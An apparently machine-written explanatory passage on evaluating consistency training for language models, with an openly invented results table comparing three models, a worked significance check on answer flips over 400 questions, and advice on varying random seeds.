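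Moving text within a prompt can reverse a result. Gautam and colleagues tested whether the model they had trained with BCT to stay calm would adopt a notorious person's views when given facts about that person. The training made the model's answers safer on average when the facts came before the question, but less safe when they came after it.

The retest also needs edits that should change the answer. The table shows made-up results for three models that look equally good on the kind of cue used in training.

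| Test | Before training | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer with the trained kind of cue | 70% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Keeps its answer with an unseen kind of cue | 70% | 90% | 71% | 94% |
| Changes its answer when a relevant fact changes | 85% | 86% | 85% | 40% |

Model A has learned what the developer wanted, Model B has learned only the trained cue, and Model C ignores most added information. The developer needs the last two rows to tell the three models apart. The same tests are useful for a voting system, because the masked copies that hide a decisive word can easily outvote the few that show it.

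The developer should run the old and the new model on the same items and count the changes in each direction. Suppose that, out of 400 questions, 40 go from wrong to right after training and 20 go from right to wrong. The net gain is 20 questions, or 5 percentage points. If training had no effect, each of the 60 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the net gain would have a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7 questions. The observed gain is 2.6 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should still examine the 20 new errors, since they may share a cause.

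A good result from one training run can also be due to chance. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the effect of the same method often varied between runs by more than its average size. A developer comparing two training methods should therefore train several copies with each, using different random seeds. Before releasing a copy, the developer has to test that copy itself, and check whether its answers to clean prompts are correct as well as consistent.
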